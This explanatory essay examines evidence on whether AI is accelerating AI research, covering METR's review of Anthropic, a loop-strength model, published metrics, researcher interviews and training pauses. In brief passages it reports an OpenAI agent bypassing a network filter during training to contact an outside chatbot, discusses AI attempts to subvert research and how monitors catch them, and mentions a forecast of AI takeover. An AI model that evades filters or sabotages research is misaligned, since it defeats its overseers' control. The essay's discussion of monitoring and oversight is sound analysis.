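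A true fourfold uplift in March would not contradict METR's result, because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not increase. If labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, quadrupling labour while compute stays fixed doubles research effort. With an elasticity of 0.5, effort rises only 1.6-fold. The comparison is loose because METR's baseline was a period when staff already had some help from AI, while the poll's baseline was no AI help. Still, it shows that researchers could be right about their own output and overestimate how much the company's progress has sped up.

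In August, before METR finished its review, Anthropic's risk report gave a lower estimate of the effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

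METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

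His argument is reasonable for details of training methods, but weaker for aggregate figures, such as how researchers divide their time, which would be less useful to a competitor.

### What companies could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. It argues that no single measure is enough. For example, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-written work were also becoming more common.

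The table compares eight of their measures with what Anthropic and OpenAI had published by early December 2026.

| Proposed measure | Closest published figures |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Scores in the documents that accompany new models |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Anthropic's poll of 130 people |
| How researchers divide their time | OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' output, which does not cover people's hours |
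| Share of AI-written work with defects, by how closely people checked it | Anthropic's estimate of how many past bugs an AI reviewer would have caught |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Accounts of individual incidents, and the share of agents' actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked |
| How computing power is divided between activities | The share of Anthropic's research compute that went to safety in one week of July |
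| Compute needed to reach a given level of performance | Each company's record of how well its models predict text |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Not among Anthropic's three measurements or in OpenAI's September account |

AI companies publish the most about what AI can do and the least about how their own work has changed. Chan and colleagues expect this pattern because companies have good reason to share strong benchmark results and may leave out weak ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

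Even the published numbers can be hard to use. Anthropic reports that in August its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' actions. Its other monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. These figures show that AI does most of the checking, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors miss. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this with experiments in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage research and counts how often its safeguards catch the attempt.

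The records of text prediction have a similar gap. OpenAI published its curve in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curves show how the first stage of training has improved over time, but not how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computing power. The measure that Chan and colleagues propose is meant to separate the two. The curves also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

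How much the extra code matters depends on how much of researchers' work is coding, so a record of how they spend their time would do more to settle the question than any of these. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could log the time automatically, but they rate this as harder than counting staff or classifying compute, because a company would have to build the software, persuade its researchers to use it and protect their privacy.

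## Whether the loop as a whole is accelerating

AI can speed up AI research without making progress self-sustaining. Progress is self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI adds at least as much research effort as the next improvement of the same size will need. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition in three terms and give rough numbers for them. On their figures for September 2026, the loop had a little over half the strength it would need to sustain itself. Both this estimate and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed could be right, although they seem to conflict.

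### The condition

Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. With no growth in staff, chips or data, AI progress keeps speeding up if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

The strength of the loop is the product of three terms, so halving any one of them halves it. The first is the returns to research effort, or how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Effort here combines people, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. The second is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. The third is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

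To measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They set the first term at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They estimate the third term by comparing models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. Each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more ECI points, which gives a value of 6.5 on the logarithmic scale their model uses. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

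They have almost no direct evidence for the second term, so they work out how large it would have to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To roughly estimate the real figure, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had quadrupled their output, each point raised output by about 9%, compounded (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087).

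With returns of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the doubling raises effort by only about 48%. The rest has to come from more people and chips, which an AI company can get but a sealed system can't.

### How much the estimate can bear

Cunningham and colleagues publish only the case in the first row below. The other rows come from putting different values into their formula.

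| Staff uplift over 16 ECI points | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Extra effort needed per point | Extra effort gained per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3 times | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twofold | 3 times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold, but staff are a third of research effort | 3 times | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold | 10 times | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Twofold | 10 times | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |

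The second row may be more accurate than the first, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate. The third row accounts for staff being only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour also has a one-third weight in research effort, quadrupling what staff produce raises effort by only about 60%.

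The fourth row gives the opposite result because it uses the highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, tenfold a year, and leaves the growth of research effort at threefold. Returns to research are then about 2.1 instead of 1, so 9% a point is more than enough.

But a tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. Tripling efficiency each year should add about 7 ECI points a year, and training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, should add about 9 to 10 more. The total of 16 to 18 is close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports for the best models since April 2024. If efficiency grew tenfold, the total would be about 25. For the total to be 15, the third term would have to be about 4 rather than 6.5. That would raise the threshold to about 12%, and 9% would again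 fall short.

A more serious worry is that 9% is an average over more than a year, so it could hide a recent rise. If staff uplift reached only 1.3 over the first eight points and then climbed to four over the next eight, the recent figure would be 14% a point, nearly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect research effort to respond more strongly to each gain in capability as models improve, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

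In October, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold uplift from its most capable internal model, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, or less than 1.5 points ahead if staff are only a third of research effort. The uplift figures come from Slack votes, which are a poor basis for either conclusion, but they suggest that the answer could change within months.

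In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any single bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out two loops that would add to the total. In one, AI reduces the compute needed to run finished models, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is weak for now, because the agents in METR's speedrun study gained little from spending more than a few thousand dollars. In the other, better models bring in money for more chips and data. With this economic loop, a company could pass the threshold of 1 even if its research loop alone fell short.

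### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop only needs AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate even if broad capability does not.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles after six months, then after five more, then after four more, because AI keeps getting better at finding improvements. Suppose also that the three doublings add four, three and two points to some measure of broad capability, because the remaining skills depend on data that better algorithms don't supply. Algorithmic progress is accelerating, but growth in broad capability slows from 0.67 points a month to 0.60, then 0.50.

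Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include other work that a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and much of programming, so it could still have large effects. It could also become broad if an AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It is also the kind a sealed system could best produce. The system's scores might rise faster and faster while outsiders found it only slightly more useful.

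### What the capability scores show

The best public models have improved faster since 2024, but the timing makes AI research agents an unlikely cause. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Coding agents could do very little AI research at that time. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated that the top score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the public trend has been fast but fairly steady.

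Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. Within a few months, developers began to use more compute when running models, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning and trained models to reason at length before answering. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, but not on the fourth, which is based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2. Those tasks allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. Some of the acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of tasks developers chose to train for.

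This kind of speed-up can end even if the loop keeps working. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that models' time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power while it was a small share of that total, but they cannot keep doing so once it is a large share.

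Anthropic's own models, by contrast, show faster progress, especially the ones it has not released. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and in the later card for Haiku 5.5 it gave a figure of 1.7. Neither card established a sustained doubling. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models, and its margin of error extends both below and above 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

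According to Infobae, METR cautions that its index may exaggerate how much the models have improved because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The first concern matters more to whether the whole loop is accelerating, because a narrow acceleration would also produce a doubling on easily checked tasks.

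### Fast progress with a weak loop

A doubling of the pace does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of strength G eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency in this model by at least

1 / (1 − G).

At a loop strength of 0.56, the figure from the fourfold uplift, AI would multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by about 2.3. The multiplier is only 1.2 at a strength of 0.19, and 10 at 0.9. AI could therefore more than double the rate of algorithmic progress while that progress still depended on the company hiring people and buying chips. If the company stopped doing so, progress would gradually slow down. In a sealed system, staff and chips are fixed from the start, so progress would slow unless the loop were stronger than 1.

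Burtsev reaches the same conclusion from a different model. Rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop is amplifying itself. More money, chips or human effort can speed up progress without changing the strength of the feedback, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress at first. Burtsev argues that researchers have to measure both the feedback and the growing difficulty of research over several generations of models, because a benchmark curve alone doesn't show either.

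He also shows that several developers can pass the threshold together when none does alone. Suppose each of two companies has an internal loop of strength 0.7 and gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared tools and people who change jobs. Their joint loop has a strength of 1.1, but each company falls back to 0.7 if it is cut off from the other. So even evidence that the industry as a whole had reached self-sustaining acceleration would not show that one isolated system could.

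Growth in chips accounts for much of the speed of progress so far. In the sum above, training compute contributed more than half of the yearly rise in ECI. METR is confident that training compute has not been growing faster at Anthropic, so if the pace of overall progress there has nearly doubled, everything else, including data and staff as well as AI, must have sped up about threefold.

Companies cannot keep buying chips at the present rate for long. *METR Time Horizons* argues that continuing the trend after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, and that AI progress would slow if developers had not built human-level AI by then. The loop could keep up the pace alone only if it passed the threshold before funding ran out.

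### The case for a weak or lossy loop

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, close to the third row of the table. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other industries, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

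Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and further progress needs exponentially more chips and money. He added in September that there was no sign yet of acceleration. METR's findings have weakened that last argument, at least for Anthropic. His other arguments still hold, but diminishing returns alone don't settle the question, because the condition already allows for them.

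The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also reports, find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because a company can progress faster while paying more for each step.

Nathan Lambert's argument for "lossy self-improvement", in Interconnects, is less about totals than about how research works. He names three sources of the friction that he expects to use up much of the gain:

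- **Narrow targets.** Agents do well when they have a single score to raise, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills.
- **Too many agents.** A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem.
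- **Competition for resources.** People decide who gets the chips. Most of the improvements that agents make today use less than $1 million of computing a day, and Lambert doubts that a company would set aside billions of dollars' worth for AI models to experiment with from start to finish.

The first two fit the results of experiments, in which agents raised scores easily, judged open questions badly and tended to repeat one another's ideas. The third is a prediction about managers, who might change their minds if agents began to use computing power better than people do. It suggests one reason why nobody has run the thought experiment at full scale. A company would have to give a large share of its computing power, its most valuable resource, to a system that could not earn any money while sealed off.

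### The case for a closing loop

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In May, Jack Clark, another of the company's leaders, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. They can point out that Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research and is getting better at choosing next steps. However, Clark's forecast is about automation, and even full automation would not guarantee that progress speeds up.

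Clark seems to accept this. He signed, in a personal capacity, a paper warning that automated research could compress years of progress into months. Other signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper still treats an intelligence explosion as uncertain, because hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it.

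Dwarkesh Patel gives a more general reason to expect a sudden change. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he says that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and that, by his account, one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, in that a very persistent system with superhuman abilities can find many easy gains. The comparison is strong for work such as speeding up code, but weaker for deciding whether a new model is better for its users, because a proof checker cannot verify that.

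METR's review somewhat supports Anthropic's side. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

### What researchers expect to hold it back

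*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth, citing technical constraints.

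Eleven of the 25 brought up computing power as a possible limit, and five brought up data. These numbers count only who raised each subject in conversation, so the 14 who didn't mention computing power did not necessarily think it was plentiful. Some of the 11 saw the shortage as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others saw physical limits.

Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them argued that generating ideas is easy but telling good ones from bad is hard. A researcher at an AI company said that human time would stop being a major constraint once models could evaluate and rank their own answers. In experiments so far where models grade their own work, the gains have faded after a few rounds.

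Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Either group could be biased. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they may have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers benefit from optimism. Several academics described a culture in which talking about an intelligence explosion could damage a career.

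The interviews are also more than a year old, and Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They invited 182 researchers, and some who took part had published on self-improvement. Still, half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and that expectation has held up well. METR has since found several unreleased models at Anthropic.

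### Forecasts and pauses

In 2025, forecasters considered a large acceleration unlikely. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8%. If ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Anthropic's 1.9 is already a good part of the way to that threefold increase. That figure would not settle the forecast, because the study relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge how much economic value the models had.

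Many people shortened their forecasts after METR's November findings. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027. He also thinks that some people are overreacting, and that others are only now taking account of what the companies had been saying for months. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

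These forecasts depend partly on whether companies and governments let development continue at full speed. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was one of several. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a pause in nearly all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

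The faster research moves, the more progress is lost during a pause in training. If the pace has doubled, a two-week pause loses as much progress as a four-week pause did before. But a pause lengthens the cycle without weakening the feedback, so a loop that had passed the threshold would accelerate again when training resumed.

Public opposition can slow progress too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local resistance helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Clark reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 industry employees signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress.

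So far these efforts have caused interruptions but no lasting slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei called on all the leading laboratories to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. By the end of October, Anthropic had finished training another of the unreleased models that METR included in its estimate.
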